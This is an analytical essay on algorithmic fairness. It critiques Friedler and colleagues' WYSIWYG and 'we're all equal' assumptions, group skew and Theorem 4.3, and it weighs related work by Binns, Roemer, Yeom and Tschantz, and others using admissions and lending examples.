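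The loss in accuracy can be small if chance decides only the close cases. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, tested this on Swiss unemployment records. Support programmes had places for a quarter of the people, and the aim was to pick those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. Choosing the people with the highest predictions was right 63.3% of the time. Giving them only half the places and drawing lots for the rest among people near the cutoff lowered this by 0.8%.

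Jain and colleagues take their moral argument from the philosopher John Broome, who holds that if people with equal claims deserve equal chances, someone with a slightly weaker claim should still have some chance. Brad Hooker objected that a lottery would be very unfair if someone with a far weaker claim won. Jain and colleagues therefore keep very strong and very weak claims out of the lottery. They also exclude criminal justice, because a court should judge each defendant without comparing them to others.

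But a lottery confined to the close cases still doesn't fully satisfy individual fairness. The draw in the Swiss test had, on average, one place for every two people. Someone ranked just above the draw was guaranteed a place, while someone at the top of the draw had roughly an even chance. The lottery therefore replaces a single jump of 100 percentage points in the chance of a place with two jumps of about 50 points, one at each edge of the draw.

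### Is fairness impossible without WYSIWYG?

In the introduction to their 2016 paper, Friedler and colleagues announce the impossibility result that nobody can guarantee fairness without WYSIWYG. Later in the paper, they state that no mechanism can guarantee fairness if, for example, there is structural bias, but they don't prove it. The 2021 version repeats the claim, again without a proof. Theorem 4.2 is a different result that assumes WYSIWYG, and the problem it describes comes from yes-or-no decisions.

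Ana scored 1400 and Ben scored 1250. They may be equally able, with Ana scoring higher only because her school drilled its pupils for the test, or Ana may be much abler. Their files are the same in both cases, so their chances of admission under any rule that uses only the files can't depend on which case is true. If they are equally able, fairness requires those chances to be nearly equal. A college that wants to be certain of treating them fairly must therefore give them nearly equal chances, even if Ana is much abler. If the college knows nothing about how scores relate to ability, the same reasoning applies to every pair of records, so it must give everyone nearly the same chance.

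This argument proves less than the prose claims, because a college can be fair under any measurement by giving everyone the same chance. Only the richness requirement rules this out.

A college can also treat applicants fairly without WYSIWYG. If it knew that drilling adds exactly 150 points, it could subtract them from Ana's score and treat the two fairly, even though the raw scores badly distort their abilities. Friedler and colleagues allow for this when they say, in a parenthesis, that the true metric is unknowable unless one assumes WYSIWYG or already has the specific mapping from constructs to records. A measurement can also make different people look alike without violating this kind of fairness. A test that gave everyone the same score would have a very high distortion, but it would never lead the college to treat similar people differently. The guarantee requires only that similar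 people have similar records, or that the college can correct the records until they do.

A college can also rely on the guarantee for only some pairs of applicants, because the proof considers each pair separately. The research on grit questionnaires suggested that they work better for comparing students from the same school than students from different schools. If their distortion is small within each school, Theorem 4.1 covers any two applicants from the same school but gives no assurance about two from different schools.

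## What if the measurement is biased against a group?

When a grit questionnaire compares students accurately within a school but not between schools, its errors depend on which school a student attends. Friedler and colleagues call this *structural bias*, meaning that the observation process changes distances between groups more than distances within them. They mainly mean groups such as races, sexes and religions, and they cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for Black students. Since WYSIWYG fails here, they set a separate goal for groups and show that a college can reach it under a different assumption.

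### Distances between groups

The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far apart two groups are. Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, explain it with an example from the mathematician Gaspard Monge, in which a worker shovels a pile of sand into a new shape with as little effort as possible. Each group is a pile of sand spread along the scale of readiness, and the Wasserstein distance is the average distance a grain travels under the plan that takes the least effort. When two groups of equal size are on a single scale, this plan pairs the weakest member of one with the weakest of the other, and so on up to the strongest. If one group has members at 0.50 and 0.80 and the other at 0.40 and 0.60, the pairs are 0.10 and 0.20 apart, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.15.

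In symbols, for groups A and B,

W(A, B) = min over π of Σ d(a, b) π(a, b),

where the plan π gives the share of the sand that goes from a to b. The plan has to use up all of A and fill all of B.

This works only if both groups lie in the same space. Readiness and test scores lie in different spaces, and the framework supplies no distance from a person's readiness to a score. The *Gromov–Wasserstein distance* gets around this by comparing shapes. Soh (2026), in *A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices*, describes it as a search for the matching between two spaces that least distorts the distances inside them. One matches x with y and x′ with y′, compares the distance from x to x′ with the distance from y to y′, and averages the difference over all such combinations:

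GW(X, Y) = ½ min over π of Σ |d_X(x, x′) − d_Y(y, y′)| π(x, y) π(x′, y′).

The formula printed in the 2016 paper omits the matching π from the sum, so there is nothing to minimize, and any space with more than one point has a positive distance from itself.

Even in its correct form, the Gromov–Wasserstein distance can miss measurement errors, because it doesn't have to match people with their own measurements. If an admissions office swapped the files of two applicants in the same group, the group's shape would stay the same and the distance would be zero. The 2016 wording of WYSIWYG had a similar weakness.

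Finding the best matching is also much harder than Friedler and colleagues thought. They say a standard algorithm can do it in time proportional to the sixth power of the number of people. Breitung, Gervens and Pörzgen (2026), in *Graph Distortion Distances, Gromov–Hausdorff and the Hardness of Gromov–Wasserstein*, prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time proportional to a fixed power of that number unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. Soh gives a second, more elementary proof. Matching each person with their own record would solve both problems, because it would expose the mixed-up files and make the search unnecessary.

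### Group skew

To compare groups, Friedler and colleagues treat each one as a single point, and take the Wasserstein distance between two groups as the distance between their points. The between-groups distance ρ_b is the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between the groups' arrangement in one space and their arrangement in the other, divided by the number of pairs of groups. The within-group distance ρ_w compares the members of each group in the two spaces, again by the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, and averages the results over the groups. *Group skew* is the ratio

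σ = ρ_b / ρ_w.

A measurement has structural bias at level t if the skew between the construct space and the observed space exceeds t.

Suppose two groups each have two applicants, one with a readiness of 0.50 and one with a readiness of 0.80. The test is exact for group 1 but lowers group 2's scores by an average of 0.10. Because each group has only two applicants of equal weight, its Gromov–Wasserstein distance is a quarter of the change in the distance between the two applicants. The table shows three ways the test might lower group 2's scores by this average.

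| Loss of the weaker and the stronger applicant in group 2 | ρ_b | ρ_w | Group skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 and 0.08 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 5 |
| 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.025 | 0 | undefined |
| 0.20 and 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 1 |

All three tests move the groups equally far apart, but haphazard errors within a group make a test look less biased against that group when bias is measured by skew. The test that lowers both applicants' scores by 0.10 is the clearest case of bias against a group, yet its skew is undefined because the within-group distance is zero. The test that lowers one applicant's score by 0.20 and leaves the other's unchanged has a skew of 1, which means it distorts no more between groups than within them.

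Group skew also doesn't account for direction. If group 1 were truly 0.10 ahead but scored 0.10 behind on the test, the distance between the groups would not change and ρ_b would be zero. The ratio therefore gives a rough indication of whether errors follow group boundaries, but it is a poor measure of how much harm they do.

To avoid dividing by zero, Friedler and colleagues randomly shift every point by up to a small amount δ before computing the ratio. This shift matters a great deal for their theorem.

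### Non-discrimination and "we're all equal"

The paper also applies this ratio to decisions. Skew between the records and the decisions is *direct discrimination*. *Non-discrimination* at level t means the skew between the construct space and the decisions is at most t. This covers the whole process, including measurement, so a college can in principle make up for a biased test by how it uses the scores.

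Friedler and colleagues describe the aim as avoiding both structural bias and direct discrimination. But if the test is biased, a college may be unable to reach non-discrimination without direct discrimination. If it treats both groups' scores the same way, the test's bias carries over into its decisions. To undo the bias, it has to treat the groups' scores differently, which counts as direct discrimination in the framework.

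A college cannot check for non-discrimination directly, but it can assume something about the construct space. The WAE assumption ("we're all equal") is that

W(X_i, X_j) < ε for every pair of groups i and j,

with distances taken in the construct space. The printed axiom requires only that some such ε exist, which is true of any groups whose distances have an upper limit, so the assumption has content only when ε is small. It allows individuals to differ as much as they like. Each group may include brilliant and hopeless applicants, provided it includes them in nearly the same proportions. Friedler and colleagues also allow a moral reading, in which the college treats groups as equal whether or not they are.

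WAE is separate from structural bias. If a test exaggerates a real difference between groups, it has structural bias even though WAE is false. But if WAE is true, almost all of any gap between the groups' scores must come from the measurement.

The college then needs a *group fairness mechanism*, a rule that uses every available decision and keeps the Wasserstein distance between any two groups' decisions at or below ε′. When admission and rejection are a distance of 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance is the difference in admission rates. An ε′ of 0.05 then means that the rates differ by at most five percentage points, which is demographic parity with a tolerance.

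### What Theorem 4.3 guarantees

Theorem 4.3 of the 2016 paper states that under WAE a group fairness mechanism keeps the skew between constructs and decisions at or below

max(ε, ε′)/δ.

The proof first puts a ceiling on ρ_b. The distance between any two groups is between 0 and ε in the construct space and between 0 and ε′ in the decision space, so it cannot change by more than the larger of ε and ε′. The random shifts supposedly keep ρ_w at or above δ, so dividing the ceiling by δ gives the bound. If ε is 0.02, ε′ is 0.05 and δ is 0.1, the bound is 0.05/0.1, or 0.5.

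In Theorem 4.1, δ was the distortion of the measurement. Here it is the size of the noise that Friedler and colleagues add to keep the ratio defined, and it doesn't depend on the test or the college. A δ of 0.5 would lower the bound to 0.1, and a δ of 0.01 would raise it to 5, although the college would admit the same people. The bound of 0.5 therefore doesn't measure how well the college treats an applicant's group.

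The proof also includes the noise only in the denominator, although the paper says that noise adds an amount of the order of δ to both the numerator and the denominator. With 0.1 added to the numerator as well, the bound would be 0.15/0.1, or 1.5, which would no longer show that the groups' positions change less than the positions of people within them.

The noise does not keep ρ_w above δ either. Take a group of two applicants who are 0.30 apart both in readiness and in the decision space. Shifting each point by up to δ changes either distance by at most 2δ, so the two distances end up differing by at most 4δ. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance is a quarter of this difference, so it is at most δ. The noise can therefore contribute at most δ in this case, whereas the proof requires it to contribute at least δ.

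The theorem holds if we drop the noise and count any within-group distance below δ as δ. The bound is then looser than necessary, since the skew in the example is at most 0.125 for two groups of equal size. But someone still has to choose δ. The useful part of the result is that the distance between any two groups changes by at most 0.05 between the constructs and the decisions. This comes from the numerator, which doesn't depend on δ, and it follows almost immediately from the premises, since the groups start and end close together.

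The theorem makes no assumption about the measurement, so it holds however biased the test is, and even if the test is worthless. A college that ignored applicants' files and admitted the same share of each group at random would meet the theorem's conditions.

### Does each assumption need its own mechanism?

Friedler and colleagues conclude that a college has to match its mechanism to its assumption, because only individual fairness mechanisms are fair under WYSIWYG and only group fairness mechanisms avoid discrimination under structural bias. They support this with two counterexamples. In both, the groups are far apart in the construct space, and the test pushes them further apart without changing the differences within each group.

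Suppose the true gap between two groups is 0.20 and the gap in their scores is 0.30. A group fairness mechanism gives both groups the same distribution of decisions, so the gap in decisions is zero, which differs from the true gap by 0.20. The paper describes this as discrimination against the abler group, whose members receive worse decisions than less able members of the other group. The paper shows that equalizing decisions doesn't guarantee non-discrimination unless WAE is true.

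An individual fairness mechanism applied to the same scores preserves the gap of 0.30, which favors the abler group by 0.10 more than its ability warrants. So when the test is biased, individual fairness mechanisms don't ensure non-discrimination either.

The two examples together do not support the paper's conclusion. The groups truly differ in both, and by the framework's own measure the individual mechanism does half as much damage as the group mechanism. If the true gap is T and the test adds B to it, equalizing the decisions changes the gap by T and following the scores changes it by B. Equalizing is better only if the true gap is smaller than the bias, so structural bias alone doesn't justify equal rates. WAE makes T close to zero, and then the paper is right that an individual mechanism applied to the raw scores passes on the bias while a group mechanism removes it.

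The claim about WYSIWYG also needs a qualification. Dwork and colleagues proved that if a rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition, the admission rates of two groups can differ by at most the Wasserstein distance between the groups. This distance is the average distance between paired members of the two groups, when they are paired to make that average as small as possible. The chances of admission in each pair differ by no more than the pair's distance, so the groups' average chances differ by no more than the average distance. If the groups are 0.02 apart in readiness and the test is exact, every Lipschitz rule admits them at rates within two percentage points of each other. WYSIWYG and WAE are then both true, and a single rule gives the college both individual fairness and near-parity. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge this as an unusual special case.

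When the groups' records differ, equalizing rates reduces individual fairness on the records. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, study the repair that achieves parity while changing a model's predictions as little as possible. For two groups of equal size, the repair gives the top woman and the top man the average of their two predictions, and does the same at every other rank. People with the same rank in their own group therefore receive the same result. Xu and Strohmer call this relative similarity and contrast it with absolute similarity, which compares people without regard to group.

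Suppose one group's predictions are 0.10 higher at every rank. The repair lowers them by 0.05 and raises the other group's by 0.05. Two people from different groups who started with the same prediction end up 0.10 apart. This violates the Lipschitz condition, no matter how large a constant multiplies the distance. Xu and Strohmer prove that repairs covering every possible prediction always create this conflict unless parity held from the start, and that partial repairs create it too. This repair would pass the two-threshold definition with an ε of 0.05 and an ε′ of 0.15.

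*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) reviews the conflict between parity and individual fairness, and describes an experiment that applied a parity repair to Adult, a standard data set on income. The loss of individual fairness grew with the Wasserstein distance between the groups, and it tended to be larger when the groups differed in their averages than when they differed in their spread.

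These results measure individual fairness by distances between records or predictions. If the test is biased, two people with the same score may differ in the trait it is meant to measure, and increasing the distance between them may correct the test's error.

### Even and uneven losses

Whether a correction for the group also helps individuals depends on how the test's errors are distributed within the group. Suppose two groups have the same distribution of readiness, and the test measures readiness exactly for group 1 but underestimates it by 0.10 for everyone in group 2. If a college adds 0.10 to every score in group 2, it recovers each applicant's readiness. Any cutoff then admits both groups at the same rate, and equally ready applicants get the same decision regardless of group.

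Now suppose that half of group 2 loses 0.20, perhaps because they took the test in a second language, and the other half loses nothing. The average loss is still 0.10, so a college that knows only the averages would make the same correction. The table shows Hal from group 1 and Iris and Jo from group 2, who all have a readiness of 0.60.

| Applicant | Readiness | Score after an even loss | Corrected | Score after an uneven loss | Corrected |
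|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Iris | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Jo | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

After the uneven loss, the correction leaves Iris and Jo 0.20 apart, as they were before. It halves the error in Iris's score and introduces an error in Jo's, which had been right. With a cutoff of 0.65, the college admits Jo and rejects Hal and Iris, although all three are equally ready.

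The groups' average scores now match. Their admission rates at a particular cutoff might still differ, but the college could fix this by admitting the same top percentage of each group. WAE is true in this example, and such a college would satisfy Theorem 4.3. Iris would still rank below many members of her own group who are no readier than she is.

A test can also be less informative about one group without lowering that group's average score. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020) models a college that estimates skill from several noisy signals, such as grades and test scores, which are less informative about one group than the other. In this model, among equally skilled students whom a college with perfect information would admit, the gap between the groups' chances of admission grows as the signals for one group become less informative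 relative to those for the other. Adding points to every score in the disadvantaged group would raise its admission rate, but would not help the college identify that group's skilled students.

### Is the conflict only apparent?

Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the two kinds of fairness don't conflict in principle. In the paper's opening example, an employer adjusts a model that favours men, and a rejected man complains that women with very similar qualifications got interviews. Binns thinks this apparent clash between group and individual fairness is a disagreement about why men and women had different qualifications on file.

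If the differences come from personal choices, the employer can compare people by their raw qualifications (an individual measure) and require that the model's predictions be equally accurate guides to performance for both sexes (a group measure). If the differences come from unjust structures, the employer can adjust the qualifications before comparing people (an individual measure) or require demographic parity (a group measure). Binns finds that the two kinds of measure conflict only when someone combines an individual measure suited to one assumption with a group measure suited to the other.

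Binns's main example is college admissions. If adversity lowers one group's SAT scores by an average of 100 points, the college can treat an applicant from that group with 1500 as similar to an applicant from the other group with 1600. Binns argues that under WAE, one of Friedler and colleagues' two assumptions, rejected applicants from the advantaged group can't complain that they had better raw scores unless they dispute WAE itself.

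This is a good objection to the claim that each assumption needs its own mechanism. In the even-loss case, a college can add 0.10 to the scores of group 2 and then apply an ordinary individual fairness mechanism to the corrected scores. The college achieves non-discrimination without imposing equal rates, because the correction produces them. Dwork and colleagues had already suggested adjusting the metric in this way, so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of the other group. They noted that some colleges add points to the SAT scores of disadvantaged students.

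*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) makes a more recent proposal with the same structure. It starts from a view close to WAE and maps the data to a corrected world in which group membership has no effect on people's features. People who are equal in that world receive equal outcomes, which is supposed to be fair to both groups and individuals.

The best defense of the framework is that WAE describes whole groups, whereas individual fairness depends on where each person stands. Suppose the college knows that one of two applicants in group 2 has a readiness of 0.70 and the other 0.50, but not which is which. Swapping their readiness values doesn't change the group's distribution, so WAE is equally true either way and can't help the college tell them apart. Assuming WAE therefore doesn't weaken the argument about Ana's and Ben's files. A college that knows nothing more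 about the test can guarantee individual fairness only by giving nearly everyone the same chance.

The reply also answers Binns's point about complaints. After the uneven loss, Hal can accept WAE completely and still object to losing a place to Jo, because the extra 0.10 compensated Jo for a loss the test never caused. In Binns's example, the 100 points is an *average*, and an average adjustment is right for everyone only if everyone lost the same amount.

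Dwork and colleagues' other method for achieving parity has a similar limit. It enforces the Lipschitz condition within each group but relaxes it between groups, because distances between groups may be less reliable. In the uneven case, the distances within group 2 are also wrong, so the method would preserve the false distance between Iris and Jo.

Binns could answer that this problem comes from the college's lack of knowledge and not from a conflict of principle. Binns gives an example of a finer adjustment, in which the college gives extra credit to a person who took an exam in a second language. If the college knew that this was why Iris lost 0.20, it could correct her score and leave Jo's alone. Under WAE, Dwork and colleagues' theorem implies that the true distances would then give both individual fairness and near-equal rates. Binns is right to the extent that the two goals are compatible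 whenever the groups are truly equal and the college can place every applicant correctly.

But a college can equalize admission rates if it knows only which group each applicant belongs to, whereas treating equals equally requires knowing how far the test misjudged each person, or at least who was misjudged in the same way. Binns makes a similar point about individual justice, the idea that people deserve to be judged on their own circumstances, and concedes that even an individually fair model generalizes about everyone with the same recorded features. A bonus for a whole group generalizes even more broadly. A college that accepts WAE can therefore equalize admission rates and still treat Hal, Iris and Jo unequally, even if everyone involved agrees about what caused the gap in scores.

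## How should one choose between the two assumptions?

The theorems show what a college can guarantee once it accepts WYSIWYG or WAE, but not which one it should accept. A college may also accept one without noticing, by using a method that relies on it. Friedler and colleagues argue that virtually all methods for making algorithms fair rely on one of the two assumptions, usually without stating it.

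### What existing methods assume

In 2021 they sorted methods by what each assumes about applicants' attributes and about outcomes, such as success in college. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions even if the records show that one group succeeded less often. This makes sense if the records are wrong and the groups' true success rates are equal, which is WAE for outcomes. Equalized odds assumes the records are accurate, which is WYSIWYG for outcomes.

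The assumption about attributes depends on the algorithm. An algorithm that learns from the unaltered files treats them as accurate. One that first alters the files, for example by moving two groups' scores closer together, usually treats the groups as equal.

| Method | Assumption about attributes | Assumption about outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Individual fairness on recorded features | WYSIWYG | WYSIWYG |
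| Equalized odds on unaltered data | WYSIWYG | WYSIWYG |
| Demographic parity on unaltered data | WYSIWYG | WAE |
| Demographic parity on altered data | WAE | WAE |

A college that imposes demographic parity on unaltered data trusts its test scores but not its records of who succeeded. This is consistent but odd, because if accurate scores are lower for one group and success depends on what they measure, the groups' true success rates should differ too.

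The sorting is also relevant to the clash between equal error rates and calibration. A score is calibrated if, among people with the same score, the same share of each group goes on to succeed. Friedler and colleagues say that the clash arises only if one trusts the recorded outcomes, since it disappears when the groups succeed at the same rate. They are right that equal success rates remove the clash, but distrusting the recorded outcomes doesn't make the true rates equal. Chouldechova's formula holds for any outcome, so if the true success rates differ, the clash also arises for the true outcomes. In the case of COMPAS, the groups' true rates of reoffending would have to be equal for the clash to disappear, so doubting that arrests track reoffending isn't enough.

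Demographic parity and equalized odds clash as well. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show that both can hold only if the groups' recorded success rates are equal or the predictions are random. Let TPR be the share of successful people who get a favourable prediction, and FPR the share of unsuccessful people who get one. If equalized odds holds, both shares are the same in every group, and

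gap in favourable predictions = gap in recorded success × (TPR − FPR).

The left side is zero only if one of the factors on the right is zero. In the paper's example, a bank finds that 33% of its experienced workers and 10% of its young workers repaid their mortgages on time. If the bank selects 30% of those who repaid and 30% of those who didn't in each group, it satisfies both criteria but learns nothing about who will repay. If it instead selects 80% of those who repaid and 20% of those who didn't, it selects 40% of the experienced workers and 26% of the young ones.

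Bargh and colleagues note that many legal and professional frameworks adopt parity because it needs no record of true outcomes. They recommend comparing the groups' success rates before relying on parity. But that comparison uses the college's records, and the college doesn't know whether they are accurate. The method for trading off fairness criteria in *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) has the same limit. It uses recorded data, and the paper acknowledges that the method can correct a biased measurement only if the recorded outcomes are close to the truth.

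In *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, Dunkelau and Duong (2022) argue for WYSIWYG, and therefore for equalized odds, in systems that predict which students will struggle. They reason that once a student has earned certain grades, the final average follows from them, even if the grading was biased. This shows that recorded grades predict the recorded average. But their construct space contains the grades that students should have received without discrimination, and they give no reason to think that the recorded grades are close to those.

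### When neither assumption holds

Most records are probably neither accurate nor so biased that they account for the whole gap between groups. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, deal with the cases in between. They start from a criterion that refers to the construct. A model shows *disparity amplification* if its predictions differ more between groups than the true outcomes do. For yes-or-no outcomes, this means

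|P(Ŷ = 1 | group 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | group 2)| > |P(Y′ = 1 | group 1) − P(Y′ = 1 | group 2)|,

where Ŷ is the prediction and Y′ the true outcome. A fairness test suits an assumption if every model that passes the test avoids amplification and every model that predicts the true outcomes perfectly passes. The second condition keeps a test from rejecting the best possible model.

Demographic parity never permits amplification, because it makes the gap in predictions zero. A perfect model satisfies it only if the groups' true outcome rates are equal, so parity suits WAE. Equalized odds suits WYSIWYG. If the records are accurate, the formula above shows that the gap in predictions can't exceed the true gap, since TPR and FPR differ by at most 1. If the records are inaccurate, the formula only keeps the gap in predictions from exceeding the recorded gap, which may be larger than the true one. For example,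 if two groups succeed equally often but their recorded success rates differ by 20 percentage points, a model that perfectly reproduces the records satisfies equalized odds, even though its rates of favourable predictions for the two groups also differ by 20 points.

Predictive parity does not limit how far a model can widen the gap between groups under either assumption. Yeom and Tschantz use a version that requires people with the same prediction, favourable or not, to succeed at the same rate in both groups. Suppose the groups' success rates are 60% and 40%, and the records are accurate. A model could give favourable predictions to 95% of the first group and 5% of the second. If 61% of those with a favourable prediction succeed in each group, and 39% of the others, the overall success rates are about 60% and 40%. The model satisfies predictive parity, even though it sorts people almost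 entirely by group and turns a 20-point gap in success rates into a 90-point gap in favourable predictions.

Avoiding amplification doesn't make a model fair. Yeom and Tschantz describe a model that is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other. If half of each group would succeed, the model gives favourable predictions to half of each group, so its predictions show no gap between them. The criterion also ignores which group is ahead. If one group is truly 10 points ahead and a model puts it 10 points behind, the two gaps are equal in size and the model passes.

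For the intermediate cases, they assume that a fraction α of the recorded gap is real:

true gap = α × recorded gap, with α between 0 and 1.

They call this the α-hybrid worldview. WAE corresponds to an α of 0, and WYSIWYG implies an α of 1. The matching test requires the gap in predictions to be at most α times the recorded gap. For example, if the recorded success rates are 60% and 40% and α is 0.5, the true gap is 10 points, and predictions may differ by at most 10 points.

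Yeom and Tschantz prove that if a model must predict success at the same rate for both groups, its accuracy on the construct is at most 1 minus half the true gap between the groups. They measure accuracy as the average of the two groups' accuracies. If the true rates are 55% and 45%, for example, accuracy is at most 95%. A model could predict success for half of each group, but it would be wrong about at least 5% of each.

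Now suppose that the true α is 0.5 but the college uses another value:

| α the college uses | Largest gap allowed | Ceiling on accuracy | Possible amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 95% | None |
| 0.2 | 4 points | 97% | None |
| 0.5 | 10 points | 100% | None |
| 0.8 | 16 points | 100% | Up to 6 points |
| 1 | 20 points | 100% | Up to 10 points |

Setting the value too low reduces accuracy, and setting it too high lets bias in the records affect the model's predictions. The ceilings apply to the best conceivable model, so they don't show how much accuracy a real model would lose.

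A college can't determine α from its records alone, because true rates of 55% and 45% could produce recorded rates of 60% and 40%, and so could true rates of 50% and 50%. Yeom and Tschantz leave the value to "social research and public dialogue". Researchers can narrow it down if they find better evidence about the true outcomes. Public dialogue can't establish how many people succeeded, but people can use it to decide which kind of mistake to risk. Restricting α to values up to 1 is also an assumption, since it rules out records that understate a real gap.

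Yeom and Tschantz offer the test as a diagnostic and deliberately provide no algorithm for passing it. They think people should respond to a failure by looking for its cause, which might be a corrupt algorithm, poor features or a mismatch between the records and the construct.

Their analysis covers only groups. Even if α is 1 and the recorded gap is correct, the records may list the wrong people as successes. Likewise, the college can't tell from an α of 0.5 whether a low score reflects Iris's ability or the language in which she took the test.

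### Is "we're all equal" a fact or a moral choice?

α describes how much of a gap is real. But a college might think it should disregard even a real gap, because the applicants didn't cause it. Friedler and colleagues' moral reading of WAE covers this case, and they say the mathematics is the same whatever the motive for assuming WAE.

In their college example, the meaning of WAE depends on the admissions policy. If the college judges applicants by their ability at admission, WAE is the claim that any group differences in the scores are errors, perhaps caused by culturally loaded questions. If it judges them by their potential at birth, WAE is a claim about that potential. If it wants to act as a social equalizer and admit applicants from different classes at about the same rate, it simply chooses WAE.

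However, the motive matters to the guarantee. If two groups differ by 0.20 in readiness at admission, deciding to overlook the difference doesn't bring them closer in the construct space, so Theorem 4.3 doesn't apply. The college has to choose a different construct, such as the readiness each applicant would have had after an average schooling, and then find a way to compare applicants by it.

In *Equality of opportunity*, the economist and political scientist John Roemer (2002) divides the causes of people's outcomes into circumstances, effort and policy. Circumstances are whatever society doesn't hold people responsible for, and people with the same circumstances form a *type*. In one example, the outcome is earning power, the circumstance is the parents' social and economic status, effort is years of schooling, and the policy is how much the state spends on each pupil. For Roemer, equal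 opportunity means that people who try equally hard do equally well, whatever their type.

But circumstances also affect how hard people try, so Roemer measures effort by a person's *rank* within their type. Suppose effort is spread evenly from 1 to 2 in an advantaged type and from 0.25 to 1.25 in a disadvantaged type. An effort of 1.25 is the highest in the disadvantaged type but only a quarter of the way up the advantaged one, so Roemer concludes that a disadvantaged person with this effort tried very hard and an advantaged person did not. The ideal policy gives people at the same rank the same outcome. Usually no policy can do this at every rank, so Roemer finds the worst-off type at each rank and chooses the policy that maximizes the average of their outcomes.

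If a college chose to compare applicants by rank within their type, WAE would be true by construction and no research could refute it, because every type has the same share of people at each rank. Admitting the top 30% of each type would then satisfy demographic parity and treat people of equal rank alike.

The result then depends mostly on how the college defines types. If Iris and Jo belong to the same type, Iris ranks lower because she took the test in a second language. If the college counts language as a circumstance, it compares her with other second-language applicants, which removes most of the disadvantage. Roemer's method treats any difference that the listed circumstances don't explain as effort, even if it comes from talent or luck. Roemer calls this politically conservative because an incomplete list of circumstances compensates people less than a full one would.

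In *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, Roemer (2024) still leaves it to the researcher to identify the circumstances that matter. Jenkins, a critic of the model, objects to any comparison of effort between people in radically unequal circumstances. The objection has some force here, since ranking first among people who had no chance to study may show something different from ranking first among people who had that chance.

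Friedler and colleagues take from Roemer the idea that the choice of assumption depends on when in life society should level the playing field. If admission happens while society should still be levelling it, they suggest WAE. If it happens when people should be held responsible for their own efforts, WYSIWYG may be right. This conflates two questions, because a college may decide that eighteen-year-olds should be held responsible for their efforts and still use a test that measures those efforts badly.

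### When are equal rates justified?

Hertweck and colleagues separate these questions. They add a space for potential, which gives WAE two versions, one about ability at admission and one about potential at birth. They call the influences between birth and admission *life's bias*. They read the original framework as recommending equal rates exactly when groups are equal in ability and the measurement makes them look different. Under that rule, a group that bad schools have made less ready is not entitled to equal rates.

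Hertweck and colleagues find this hard to defend morally. Applicants are no more responsible for a bad school than for a biased test, so if the college should correct for one, it seems it should also correct for the other. But not every influence on ability is unjust. Some philosophers see no injustice in the advantage children gain when their parents read them bedtime stories. Luck egalitarians, who object to any inequality that people didn't bring about by their own choices, would disagree. Under the resulting rule, a decision maker should equalize rates if and only if the groups had equal potential and either the measurement is biased or the difference in ability arose unjustly.

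They then argue against their own rule, using two cases in which the measurement is accurate. In the first, injustice forces many mothers from one group to live near factories whose pollution causes a severe congenital disorder. A treatment before birth prevents the disorder but causes migraines, and a perfect test identifies who needs it. If 20 in every 1,000 pregnancies need treatment in that group and 10 in the other, the rule requires equal treatment rates, which would leave some children with the disorder or give others migraines unnecessarily. Nobody has reason to prefer that to treating exactly those who need it.

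In the second case, drones rescue people from a flood. One group lives mostly in a dense city and the other mostly in suburbs, where each drone saves fewer people. A system that maximizes lives saved might give city dwellers ten times the chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues think more equal chances would be fairer here even if no injustice led people to live where they do, though they would balance this against the number of lives saved. This case is less convincing, because if the relevant construct is the need for rescue, the groups are equal in it, and something like WAE is true after all.

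The medical case refutes the rule, and Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) explain why in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*. They add a *utility space* after the decision space to represent how much a decision helps or harms the person it concerns. A job interview benefits any qualified candidate, so equal interview rates distribute a benefit equally. Treatment benefits only people who would otherwise fall ill, and a loan benefits only people who can repay it. The argument from unjust circumstances to equal rates therefore also needs the premise that the favourable decision is good for whoever receives it.

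This also gives Dunkelau and Duong a better argument than the one based on WYSIWYG. They point out that a struggling student gains from extra help, while a student who is doing well gains from being left alone. A correct prediction is therefore the favourable outcome for both, which supports comparing error rates. But the college still needs to know who was truly struggling. Weerts and colleagues rule out error rates when the recorded outcomes are biased, because predictions would be checked against inaccurate records.

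Even a well-chosen criterion can fail once an algorithm enforces it. Weerts and colleagues examine the method of Hardt, Price and Srebro, which gives each group its own cutoff. If a score is an accurate probability and correct decisions cost nothing, the best cutoff is

t = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

A lender who thinks a default is four times as bad as turning away a good borrower should lend to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. A cutoff of 67% for women would imply that a default by a woman is only twice as bad as turning away a good borrower. There may be a reason to think so, but the algorithm picks the cutoff to satisfy the criterion either way.

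Cutoffs also can't make a model more informative. If a diagnostic model works less well for one group, the method may equalize the error rates by adding random errors for the other group, which harms some patients and helps none. But when the number of interviews is fixed, a place that one candidate loses goes to someone else.

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, a recent reply, accepts that WAE is a moral choice and builds on it. It describes a corrected world, "fictitious and normatively desired", in which groups succeed at the same rate, so demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity can all hold at once. It tests two ways of approximating such a world, on simulated data and on American mortgage applications, and reports that the criteria no longer conflict and that fairness no longer reduces accuracy.

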